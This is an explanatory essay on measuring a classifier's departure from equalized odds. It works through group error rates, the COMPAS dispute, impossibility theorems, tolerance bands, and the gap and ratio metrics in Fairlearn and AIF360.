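# Measuring how far a classifier departs from equal error rates across groups

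## Error rates by group and the equalized odds condition

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into a fixed set of labels. A bank may use one to predict which loan applicants will probably repay, a court to assess whether a defendant is likely to be arrested again, and a doctor to help diagnose a patient. All classifiers make mistakes, and these can affect some groups more than others. For example, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that face recognition tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology show persistent differences in performance between demographic groups.

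According to *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, researchers have proposed dozens of statistical conditions for calling a classifier fair. Equalized odds, among the best known, holds when the classifier errs at the same rates in every group. An auditor can test whether the condition holds or measure the degree of violation, which is zero when the condition holds exactly and grows as the classifier departs from it. Both approaches start from the error rates in each group.

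### Labels, groups and error rates

Each person has a true label, which is the correct answer for that person, and a predicted label, which is the classifier's answer. When there are only two labels, one is called "positive" and the other "negative". Positive need not mean good. A lender may treat either repayment or default as the positive label, and the choice determines which mistakes count as false positives and which as false negatives. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a frequent source of confusion, so it is worth checking which label is positive before reading any table of error rates.

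The protected attribute is the characteristic, such as race, sex or state of residence, that divides people into the groups being compared. It can have many values. An auditor who cares about several attributes can merge them into one, so that each combination of race and sex, for example, becomes a separate group. This is a formal convenience, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it does not by itself address the distinctive disadvantages that people in several protected categories may face.

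Each group's confusion matrix shows how often each true label receives each predicted label. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) uses an invented example in which a bank has 8,000 past mortgage applications, 6,000 from experienced workers and 2,000 from young ones. The positive label means the applicant repaid on time.

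| Group and true label | Predicted to repay | Predicted not to repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, repaid | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Experienced, did not repay | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Young, repaid | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Young, did not repay | 540 | 1,260 | 1,800 |

The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Here it is about 33% for experienced workers (2,000 out of 6,000) and 10% for young workers (200 out of 2,000).

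A group-conditional error rate is the share of one group's members with a given true label whom the classifier gets wrong. With two labels, there are two such rates. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people who receive a positive prediction. Here it is 30% in both groups (1,200 of 4,000 among experienced workers and 540 of 1,800 among young ones). The false negative rate is the share of truly positive people who receive a negative prediction, which is 70% in both groups (1,400 of 2,000 and 140 of 200). Each rate is calculated only over people who share a group and a true label, so the two groups can have identical error rates even though they differ in size and base rate. Dividing the counts in each row of the confusion matrix by the row total gives a table of rates, which is the usual form for comparing groups.

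Most authors use "true positive" for a person whom the classifier correctly predicts to be positive, and the true positive rate is then one minus the false negative rate. Others use the term for everyone whose true label is positive, whatever the prediction. "Truly positive" is a safer name for that larger set.

All of these rates depend on the recorded true label, which can be a poor proxy for what the classifier's users care about. In criminal justice, the label is usually a new arrest, which is not the same as a new crime. *The Fairness Field Guide*, a survey, recounts a medical case that Obermeyer and colleagues published in 2019. A tool applied to roughly 200 million people a year in the United States used the predicted cost of a patient's health care as a measure of sickness. Black patients face more barriers to care, so their care tends to cost less. Black patients made up 17.7% of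 those the tool selected for extra help; Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% without the bias. Error rates computed against cost could have been equal across groups without revealing this bias.

### The condition for two labels

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named equalized odds and gave its standard definition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if, among people with the same true label, its prediction does not depend on the group. In lending, for example, people who would repay have the same chance of a positive prediction in every group, and people who would not repay also have the same chance as each other in every group.

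In symbols, let Y be a person's true label, Ŷ the predicted label and G the group, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Equalized odds holds when Ŷ and G are independent conditional on Y. For two labels this means that, for every pair of groups g and h,

A classifier satisfies equalized odds across groups g and h if P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = h) for both y = 0 and y = 1.

The left side is the probability of a positive prediction for a member of group g whose true label is y. The equation requires equal false positive rates across groups at y = 0 and equal true positive rates at y = 1, which also makes the false negative rates equal. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires equality only at y = 1 and so protects only people who merit the desirable outcome.

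The mortgage classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it is useless because it selects 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, as a lottery would. A classifier that gives everybody the same label also satisfies equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues point out, and so does one that never errs. Equalized odds requires error rates to be equal across groups but does not limit how high they are.

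An auditor can check equalized odds knowing only each person's group, true label and prediction, so the check is possible even when a company keeps its classifier's inner workings secret. But Hardt and colleagues proved that no test restricted to these three facts can distinguish certain situations that produce the same statistics in different ways, even where people might well judge one fair and another unfair.

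People also disagree about whether equal error rates are desirable. When base rates differ between groups, the most accurate classifier will generally have different error rates in each. Forcing the rates to be equal then means predicting less accurately for some group than is possible, and it is fair to ask who gains from that. Barocas and colleagues reply in their chapter that unequal error rates show who is harmed by misclassification, and that these are often people whom society already treats badly. Measuring the rates also gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data for the group that the classifier serves worst. The objection seems to me a much stronger argument against imposing equality however much accuracy is lost than against measuring how unequal the rates are.

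### More than two labels

Many classifiers choose among several labels. The definition that Hardt and colleagues gave already covers them, because independence conditional on the true label makes sense for any number of labels. Written out, multiclass equalized odds holds when, for every true label y and every predicted label z, the probability

P(Ŷ = z | Y = y, G = g)

is the same in every group g. In other words, all groups have the same confusion matrix. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, call this the term-by-term version, since it compares the matrices entry by entry. With two labels nothing has changed: each row of rates sums to one, so the false positive rate and the false negative rate fix the whole matrix. With five labels, each group's matrix has 20 entries that can vary independently.

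Equalized odds requires the rate of each kind of error, given the true label, to be the same across groups, because mistakes about the same true label can have very different consequences. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2025) uses the example of a heart attack. A doctor who mistakes it for an anxiety attack may deny the patient care, while one who mistakes it for a stroke may only delay the right care. If the first mistake is more common in one group, its members are worse off even when the total number of missed heart attacks is the same.

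A weaker rule would compare only how often the classifier gets each label right. In an earlier paper, *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* (2022), the same three researchers constructed a pair of matrices to show what this rule lets through. Suppose that the three unnamed labels in their example stand for anxiety attack, stroke and heart attack. For patients who are in fact having a heart attack, the rates are these:

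| | Predicted anxiety attack | Predicted stroke | Predicted heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| The other group | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The classifier recognises 70% of heart attacks in both groups, so this row satisfies the weaker rule. But the rate at which it misclassifies heart attacks as anxiety is six times as high in the second group as in the first, so multiclass equalized odds correctly fails.

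The strict version is not always appropriate. Putzel and Lee think it is important for a classifier that predicts whether a released prisoner will reoffend within one year, two years, three years or never, because predicting three years when the truth is one is a much worse mistake than predicting three when the truth is two. They suggest that equal rates of correct prediction may be enough when a college sorts accepted applicants into an honours programme, places with a scholarship and ordinary places, since every outcome is good, although a misclassification could still deny an applicant a scholarship. Sabato and colleagues also allow an auditor who regards some mistakes as equivalent to merge the corresponding predicted labels and compare the smaller matrices that result.

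### Equal selection rates and calibration

Equalized odds is easy to confuse with two other conditions. One is equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity or statistical parity, which requires that the same share of each group receive a positive prediction, whatever the true labels are. Bargh and colleagues observe that this condition is therefore practical when reliable true labels are unavailable, and that many legal and professional frameworks rely on it. But a perfect classifier can violate it. In the mortgage example, selecting exactly the people who would repay means selecting 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young ones. A bank could also satisfy the condition by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other.

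Calibration within groups applies to risk scores, which are estimated probabilities of a positive label. It requires every score to match the actual share of positives in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group who receive a score of 30% are truly positive. Equalized odds instead takes people with the same true label and compares how often the classifier predicts that label correctly in each group.

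A tool's scores can be equally well calibrated for two groups even when its error rates differ between them. The standard example is COMPAS, which American courts use to score defendants' risk of a new arrest. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) review the case in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Angwin and colleagues had found that the tool more often mislabelled African-American defendants as higher-risk and white defendants as lower-risk. Later analysts replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings were correct, and some conflict between calibration and equal error rates is unavoidable outside special cases.

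### Three classifiers that fail the condition

In an example population of 10,000 people, 8,000 are in group A and 2,000 are in group B. To keep the example simple, both groups have a base rate of 10%, so 800 people in A and 200 in B are truly positive, while 7,200 in A and 1,800 in B are truly negative.

Three classifiers make predictions for these people. Each has a false negative rate of 20% in both groups, so each misses 160 truly positive people in A and 40 in B. They differ only in their false positive rates.

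| Classifier | Group | False positive rate | Truly negative, predicted positive | Truly negative, predicted negative | Truly positive, predicted negative | Truly positive, predicted positive | All predicted positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2% | 144 | 7,056 | 160 | 640 | 784 |
| 1 | B | 6% | 108 | 1,692 | 40 | 160 | 268 |
| 2 | A | 20% | 1,440 | 5,760 | 160 | 640 | 2,080 |
| 2 | B | 26% | 468 | 1,332 | 40 | 160 | 628 |
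| 3 | A | 6% | 432 | 6,768 | 160 | 640 | 1,072 |
| 3 | B | 2% | 36 | 1,764 | 40 | 160 | 196 |

Raw counts of false positives can be misleading. Classifier 1 produces more false positives in group A than in group B (144 against 108), but A has four times as many truly negative people, so the false positive rate is higher in B. Classifier 3 has the same two rates with the groups exchanged, so the rate is higher in A, the larger group. Classifier 2 produces far more false positives in both groups than either of the other classifiers.

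In all three, the false negative rates match across groups but the false positive rates differ. All three therefore fail equalized odds, but failing the condition does not show which is worst.

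## Why a degree can say more than a verdict

Classifiers 1, 2 and 3 all get the same verdict, and so would almost any other classifier, because error rates are almost never exactly equal. Two groups with 7 and 11 truly negative people can share a false positive rate only if it is 0% or 100%, since no other number of sevenths equals a number of elevenths. Larger groups allow more matches, but exact matches are still rare. Suppose a classifier's long-run false positive rate is 10% in each of two groups, and an auditor checks 30 truly negative people from each. The two samples will have the same number of false positives only about 17% of the time. With 100,000 people from each group and a rate of 5%, this falls to about 0.4%. An auditor who insists on exact equality will usually fail even a classifier that treats both groups alike, and collecting more data makes this more likely.

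A condition that almost every classifier fails doesn't help us choose between them. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) instead ask which of two unfair algorithms is more unfair. They point out that designers often have only unfair options. In their example, two classifiers, here called P and Q, are applied to ten people in three groups.

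| Classifier and rate | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, false positive rate | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| P, false negative rate | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Q, false positive rate | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Q, false negative rate | 100% | 100% | 33% |

P and Q both fail equalized odds. By the gap between the highest and lowest group rates, P is worse. The two classifiers tie on false positives, with a gap of 67 points, but the gap in false negatives is 100 points for P and 67 for Q. Yet P misclassifies four of the ten people and Q six, and Q also scores worse on an inequality index that Speicher and colleagues borrow from economics and apply to individuals. Measurement alone does not settle which classifier is worse, because somebody has to choose the measure, but anyone who prefers P or Q now has to explain which kind of inequality they care about.

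### Significance tests and sample size

A natural repair is to fail a classifier only when the gap between groups is too large to put down to chance. The standard test for two rates divides the gap by the amount that chance alone would typically produce. With n truly negative people in each group and an overall false positive rate of p,

z = gap / √(2p(1 − p)/n).

By convention, the gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Here are two classifiers that an auditor might test this way:

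| False positive rates | Truly negative people per group | Gap | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 30 | 10 points | about 1.1 | Not significant, so it passes |
| 5% and 6% | 100,000 | 1 point | about 9.8 | Significant, so it fails |

The classifier with a ten-point gap passes the significance test even though it wrongly flags one group twice as often as the other, while the classifier with a one-point gap fails by a wide margin. This happens because, for a given gap, z grows with the square root of the sample size, which gives a company that wants to pass a reason to check as few people as possible. With the same error rates, the ten-point gap would become significant at about 98 people per group, and the one-point gap would stop being significant below about 4,000.

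A classifier with a larger z does not necessarily have a larger gap either. If the 10,000 people in the running example were a sample from a larger population, Classifiers 1, 2 and 3 would have z values of about 9.2, 5.6 and 6.8. Classifier 2 has the largest gap, six points, but the smallest z, mainly because rates near 20% vary more from sample to sample than rates near 2%.

A significance test checks whether the data are enough to rule out equal rates, so it is a mistake to read "not significant" as "fair". In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) simulated a policy that gives the longest permitted sentence to defendants whom COMPAS rates as high-risk and the shortest to everyone else. At four of five levels of offence seriousness, the difference between Black and white defendants' average sentences was significant at the 1% level. The difference was not significant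 at the most serious level, but the sample there was small, so the result is not evidence of equal treatment. A confidence interval, which gives a range of plausible gaps, would keep the size of the gap separate from the uncertainty about it.

### The COMPAS dispute

A different problem with verdicts is that people can reach opposite ones from the same data, as the argument over COMPAS shows. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* is the technical account behind the finding by Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica. They followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, and counted everyone COMPAS scored above "low" as higher-risk. The positive label is a new arrest within two years.

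| Group and true label | Labelled low-risk | Labelled higher-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black, not rearrested | 990 | 805 |
| Black, rearrested | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, not rearrested | 1,139 | 349 |
| White, rearrested | 461 | 505 |

The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white ones. The false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, at 28% compared with 48%. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the right condition was predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values. This means that the same share of the people labelled higher-risk in each group reoffend. By ProPublica's counts, the shares are 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones.

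So predictive parity fails too, by four points. Anyone who calls COMPAS fair in Northpointe's sense is treating a four-point gap as small enough, while COMPAS's critics treated gaps of about 20 points as too large. Both sides were judging how large a gap was acceptable, and I think the dispute would have been clearer if they had said so.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that a data-processing error raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the positive predictive values that Northpointe cited. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates that its critics cited, because those rates do not depend directly on the base rate.

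### Why the conditions conflict

Chouldechova showed why some disagreement of this kind was unavoidable. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for its false positive and false negative rates and PPV for its positive predictive value. The classifier correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) people and wrongly flags (1 − p) × N × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Rearranging gives

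FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier makes no false positives or never flags a truly positive person. In Chouldechova's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. A tool with a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups would have false positive rates of 45% and 28%. She also calculated that the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise to about 70% to equalise the false positive rates in COMPAS while giving Black defendants the same PPV as white ones.

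Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem for risk scores. Unless perfect prediction is possible or the base rates are equal, a risk score cannot meet all three of these conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for truly positive people in each group, and the same average score for truly negative people in each group. Bargh and colleagues show that when base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both equal selection rates and equalized odds only if it selects at random, without regard to the true label. They recommend comparing base rates before relying on equal selection rates as a test.

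Outside these special cases, an auditor who checks a tool against every condition knows beforehand that it will fail at least one, but can still learn something useful by measuring how badly it fails each.

### What a small tolerance changes

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score comes within a small margin of meeting all three conditions, the data must be close to allowing perfect prediction or to having equal base rates. The permitted distance from these cases shrinks to zero as the margin does. However, the theorem as stated does not specify how large that distance is for a margin of, say, five points, and in practice it can be large.

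Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, worked this out for the related conditions of nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. A group's accuracy is the average of its rates of correct prediction for truly positive and truly negative people, weighted by the number of each. If a second group has the same error rates but a base rate d higher, its accuracy differs by d times the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. Allowing each of the three quantities to differ between groups by up to t can offset a change of at most 2t. So the conditions are compatible when a group's false positive and false negative rates are within about 2t/d of each other.

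Now picture every combination of the two error rates as a point in a square. The compatible combinations form a band along the diagonal, and as long as 2t is no more than d, the band covers this share of the square:

4t/d − 4t²/d².

When base rates differ by 20 points, a tolerance of one point allows a band covering 19% of the square, and a tolerance of five points allows one covering 75%. Zero tolerance allows only the diagonal line. These shares are not the chance of finding a good classifier, because the band also includes useless ones, such as a classifier that errs 90% of the time on each true label.

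For the harder case of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV together, Bell and colleagues found no such formula, so they counted the compatible combinations on a grid. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points, though these totals depend on how fine the grid is. With no tolerance, every compatible combination had equal base rates, but with a tolerance of five points, there were many even when base rates differed by almost 20 points.

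They then used five real datasets, which gave 32 pairings of a prediction task with a protected attribute. For each pairing, an optimisation program searched for a selection of people for which all three quantities nearly matched across groups. It found one for at least some selection sizes in 29 of the 32 pairings. Success did not depend only on how far apart the base rates were. In a task based on a German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban students had base rates of 27% and 9%, and no selection worked. In an American task about travel time, the widest gap between racial groups was larger, at about 21 points, but the base rates were closer to 50%, and the program succeeded when selecting between 5% and 55% of people.

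The program could see the true labels, which weakens this evidence. It showed that an acceptable set of people exists, but building a classifier that finds such a set without the labels is much harder. Bell and colleagues leave that as an open problem.

Allowing some difference in error rates between groups can also allow higher accuracy. In *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, Zhong and Tandon (2024) measure the gaps between groups in false positive and true positive rates and take the larger of the two. They then calculate an upper bound on accuracy for any classifier that keeps this larger gap within a given limit.

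| Dataset | Exact equality | Gaps of up to 5 points | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.5% | 72.3% | 80.1% |
| Law school | 72.4% | 74.3% | 81.4% |
| Adult income | 89.0% | 90.9% | 91.4% |

These are estimated ceilings on accuracy, and real classifiers may fall short of them by different amounts, so the difference between two ceilings is not the accuracy a real tool would lose. Still, a five-point tolerance recovers most of the drop in the ceiling for predicting income, but only about a quarter of it for COMPAS.

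### Unfairness as a matter of degree

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, add a moral argument to the practical ones above. They argue that this kind of unfairness is scalar, meaning it comes in degrees. If it is bad for a score to overstate the risk posed by one group, it is generally worse to overstate it by more.

Under the sentencing policy that Chouldechova simulated, the difference between the two groups' average sentences, among people who are not rearrested, equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. If sentences run from zero to 12 months, a gap of 21 points, as in ProPublica's data, means that Black defendants in this group get sentences about two and a half months longer on average. A gap of two points would add only about a week, but a verdict of "unfair" would apply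 equally to both gaps.

Elzayn and Goldin then derive an equation that links the different kinds of unfairness to accuracy. It applies to two groups and to a score that is globally calibrated: of all the people who receive a score of 30%, taking both groups together, 30% are truly positive. This is weaker than calibration within groups. Two kinds of departure enter the equation:

- Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same true label.
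- Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' shares of truly positive people among those with the same score.

Each difference gets a weight, which is the share of the population it concerns multiplied by g(1 − g), where g is the share of those people who belong to the first group. A difference therefore counts for most when it concerns many people and the groups are evenly mixed among them. Adding everything up gives

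weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group prevalence.

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the true label (1 or 0). The difference in group prevalence is the first group's share of truly positive people minus its share of truly negative people. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

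The proof uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. Y is the true label, Z is the score, and G is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. A quantity's covariance with G equals the difference between its group averages multiplied by g(1 − g), where g is the first group's share of the population. B is the weighted imbalance, M is the weighted miscalibration, and D is the difference in prevalence between the groups.

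1. Split the covariance of Y and G into a part among people with the same score, which is M, and a part between different scores. Global calibration makes the second part equal to the covariance of Z and G. So Cov(Y, G) = M + Cov(Z, G).
2. Split Cov(Z, G) by true label in the same way. The part among people with the same label is B. The part between labels is Var(Y) × r × D, where r is the average score of truly positive people minus that of truly negative people.
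3. With two labels, Cov(Y, G) = Var(Y) × D. Substituting this and step 2 into step 1 gives B + M = Var(Y) × (1 − r) × D.
4. For a globally calibrated score, r = Var(Z)/Var(Y), and the mean squared error is Var(Y) − Var(Z). So Var(Y) × (1 − r) is the mean squared error, which completes the proof.

Suppose a score has a mean squared error of 0.20, and the first group makes up 60% of truly positive people and 40% of truly negative people. The budget is 0.20 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04. If the score is perfectly calibrated within each group, the whole 0.04 has to appear as imbalance. With equal numbers of truly positive and truly negative people, each weight is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the two differences in average score must add up to 0.04/0.12, or about 33 points. For example, the first group's average score could be about 17 points higher than the second group's among both truly positive and truly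 negative people. If the mean squared error were half as large, the two differences would add up to half as much.

The equation directly implies the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. If there is no imbalance or miscalibration, the budget is zero, so either the error is zero or the base rates are equal. The equation also fits a result from Bell and colleagues, who found more compatible combinations at high PPVs than at low ones (10,007 in the top quarter of the range, compared with 7,554 in the bottom quarter).

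Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation on four standard datasets, including COMPAS, with four types of model. As they gave the models more information, error and the total both fell, staying close to the predicted line. Since the equation is a theorem, this mainly confirms that estimates from limited data are good enough to use it. In a more revealing experiment, they applied nine existing fairness methods from two software libraries, plus their own method, which penalises imbalance during training. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other and to reduce accuracy, which raised the total. On COMPAS, reducing the imbalance among truly positive people reversed the direction of the imbalance among truly negative people. The results are charts without values, so they are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

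### The equation applied to classifiers

A classifier's labels are easy to turn into scores. Each person's score is the share of all people with the same prediction who are truly positive, which for a positive prediction is the overall PPV. These scores are globally calibrated by construction. Imbalance then depends on the gaps between groups in true positive and false positive rates, and miscalibration depends on how much the truly positive share differs between groups for each prediction.

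For ProPublica's counts, with Black defendants as the first group, the mean squared error is 0.226 and the difference in group prevalence is 0.116, so the budget is about 0.026. Imbalance accounts for 0.015 of this and miscalibration for 0.012 (the parts are rounded). Miscalibration is larger than Northpointe's defence would suggest. Most of it comes from defendants labelled low-risk, among whom 35% of the Black defendants and 29% of the white defendants were rearrested. The split is only a rough illustration, because the data-processing error affects these figures and COMPAS's original ten-point scores may be better calibrated than two broad categories.

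The word "budget" can mislead, because the terms have signs and can cancel. In the running example, group B makes up 20% of both truly positive and truly negative people, so the difference in group prevalence is zero and so is the budget. Yet Classifier 1 has a false positive rate of 6% in B and 2% in A. The imbalance against B is about +0.004. Miscalibration is about −0.004, since only 60% of the people flagged in B are truly positive, compared with 82% in A, and the two terms cancel exactly. Both terms reflect the same excess of false positives, so nobody in B is better off because they cancel. The total can therefore be zero even when equalized odds fails, so it does not measure the degree of violation. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that terms can offset each other and do not claim that this makes the result ethically acceptable. Someone who wants to know how unfair a tool is should look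 at the separate terms.

Two other limits are that a score may stop being globally calibrated when the population changes and that the equation covers only two groups. The link with accuracy is also weaker when the outcome is a quantity, such as income, instead of one of two labels. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example with such an outcome in which an imperfect score has no imbalance or miscalibration, even though the groups' average outcomes differ.

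### The case for verdicts

A regulator has to decide whether a company may use a tool, and a degree of unfairness such as 0.04 settles that only when there is a threshold to compare it with, which the law can supply. But a verdict alone doesn't show how large the measured gap is, whereas anyone who knows the gap and the threshold can work out the verdict. If the threshold later seems too lenient, an auditor with the original measurements can apply a stricter one. An organisation could measure first and then choose a tolerance that it meets, so Bell and colleagues advise setting the tolerance beforehand, in consultation with stakeholders and experts in the field.

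Some wrongs do not depend on how far error rates differ across groups. A lender that deliberately rejects an applicant because of her race has wronged her, even if it does so only once and its error rates barely change. A small gap in error rates is no defence, and a ban on such conduct should not depend on finding a gap.

A number can also make harm seem normal. A four-point gap sounds small, but in Classifier 1 it means that 72 more truly negative people in group B receive a positive prediction than would at group A's rate. Small gaps may also grow. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, cite evidence that people absorb the biases of the systems they use, so that small errors of judgement can build into larger ones. I take this worry seriously, but verdicts have the same problem. A five-point tolerance would pass Classifier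 1 without reporting those 72 people. If a strict rule fails almost every classifier, decision makers will probably learn to ignore failure. Bian and You conclude that researchers need better measures.

The strongest objection is that a single score can hide who is harmed. Classifiers 1 and 3 have the same four-point gap in false positive rates, but in opposite directions. Bian and You note that merging several groups into two can hide more. Even a correct comparison between groups can miss unfairness within them, and Speicher and colleagues found that reducing unfairness between groups can increase it within groups. A verdict omits all of this too, so the remedy is to keep the score and publish each group's error rates with it.

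## Gaps and ratios between error rates

Most audits reduce the groups' error rates to a single number that measures how far they differ. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration*, show that this number depends on four choices: which rate to calculate, which groups to compare, whether to subtract or divide, and how to combine the results. Two careful auditors who choose differently can rank the same classifiers in opposite orders.

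### Subtracting and dividing

For one error rate and two groups, the gap is one group's rate minus the other's, and the ratio is one rate divided by the other. These are the false positive rates of the three example classifiers, with the larger rate on top in each ratio:

| Classifier | Rate in A | Rate in B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | 6 points | 1.3 |
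| 3 | 6% | 2% | 4 points | 3.0 |

Classifier 2 is the worst of the three by the gap and the best by the ratio.

Multiplying the gap in false positive rates by the number of truly negative people in the worse-off group gives the number of false positives that group would avoid if it had the other group's rate. This number is 72 in group B for Classifier 1, 108 in group B for Classifier 2, and 288 in group A for Classifier 3. Neither the gap nor the ratio depends on group size. Classifiers 1 and 3 have the same gap and the same ratio, but the number of avoidable false positives is four times as large for Classifier 3.

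Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, put the ratio on the same scale as the gap, so that zero means equality and one is the worst possible value:

ratio measure = 1 − smaller rate/larger rate = gap/larger rate.

The ratio measure divides the gap by the larger error rate, and is set to zero if both rates are zero. Since the larger rate cannot exceed one, the ratio measure is never smaller than the gap, so keeping it below 0.05 also keeps the gap below five percentage points. A small gap, however, does not guarantee a small ratio measure. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, false positive rates of 2% for Black defendants and 1% for white defendants give a gap of only one point, but Black defendants are twice as likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk.

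Despite such differences, researchers often seem to choose a measure by custom. Yeh and colleagues asked five teams that had trained classifiers with one of these measures why they had picked it. All five had used the gap, simply because earlier papers did.

### Counting errors or correct predictions

The gap between two groups is the same whether an auditor compares error rates or rates of correct predictions, but the ratio depends on which the auditor uses. Classifier 1 has false positive rates of 2% and 6%, so its true negative rates are 98% and 94%. Both pairs differ by four percentage points. The smaller false positive rate is 0.33 times the larger, while the smaller true negative rate is 0.96 times the larger, so an auditor could make the classifier look fairer by reporting the ratio of true negative rates.

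The `equalized_odds_ratio` function in Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for fairness audits, divides the lowest group false positive rate by the highest, does the same for the true positive rate, and returns the smaller ratio. The false positive rate counts mistakes while the true positive rate counts correct predictions, so the same difference in errors can produce very different ratios. If a medical test misses 1% of sick people in one group and 4% in another, the true positive rates are 99% and 96%, and their ratio is 0.97, which is close to parity. If the false positive rates were 1% and 4%, their ratio would be 0.25.

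The result therefore depends on which label the auditor calls positive. For Classifier 1, the function returns 0.33. If the auditor only swaps the names of the two labels, the old true negative rate becomes the true positive rate, and the function returns 0.96. The gap is four points either way. For an auditor worried about missed positives, it is better to divide the false negative rates directly, and AIF360 (AI Fairness 360), another open-source library, has a function for this.

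### A ratio test that COMPAS passed

A ratio test with only a lower limit can pass a classifier despite a large disparity. In *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, Yuan and Wang (2024) used ProPublica's COMPAS data to compare African-American defendants with all other defendants. Like ProPublica, they counted any score above "low" as a positive prediction. One of their tests divided the share of African-American defendants with a positive prediction by the share of other defendants with one, and required a ratio of at least 0.8. COMPAS passed with a ratio of 1.81.

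The test came from hiring, where a positive prediction is good news and a group suffers when it gets too few. In COMPAS, a positive prediction is bad news. A figure of 1.81 means that African-American defendants were 81% more likely to be flagged as risky, which is the very disparity that the audit was looking for. The gaps told a different story:

| Rate | Gap | Result with a limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
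| Share flagged as risky | 0.26 | Fails |
| True positive rate | 0.23 | Fails |
| False positive rate | 0.22 | Fails |

Yuan and Wang noticed the contradiction, explained that swapping the groups changes the ratio, and dropped the ratio from their analysis of COMPAS. They could instead have repaired it by dividing the smaller share by the larger, which gives 0.55 and fails. Comparing the shares of defendants who were not flagged gives about 0.6, which also fails.

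They found no formal guidance on limiting the gaps, so they took 0.2 from the hiring rule, which allows one group's rate to be up to 20% lower than another's. That 20% is relative to the other group's rate, but they used it as a limit of 20 percentage points on the gap. All three example classifiers would pass under this limit, including the two that wrongly flag one group three times as often as the other.

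### Combining false positives and false negatives

Equalized odds compares two error rates across groups, so an auditor who wants one number has to combine two comparisons. The table gives the two libraries' current definitions and their results for the example. AIF360 asks the user to name a privileged and an unprivileged group, and here B is the unprivileged one.

| Function | What it returns | Classifier 1 | Classifier 3 |
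|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, `equalized_odds_difference` | The larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The same, with the option `agg='mean'` | The mean of the two gaps | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fairlearn, `equalized_odds_ratio` | The smaller of the two ratios | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| AIF360, `equalized_odds_difference` | The larger of the two gaps, ignoring signs | 0.04 | 0.04 |
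| AIF360, `average_abs_odds_difference` | The mean of the two gaps, ignoring signs | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| AIF360, `average_odds_difference` | The mean of the two gaps, keeping signs | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| AIF360, `false_positive_rate_ratio` | The unprivileged group's rate divided by the privileged group's | 3.0 | 0.33 |

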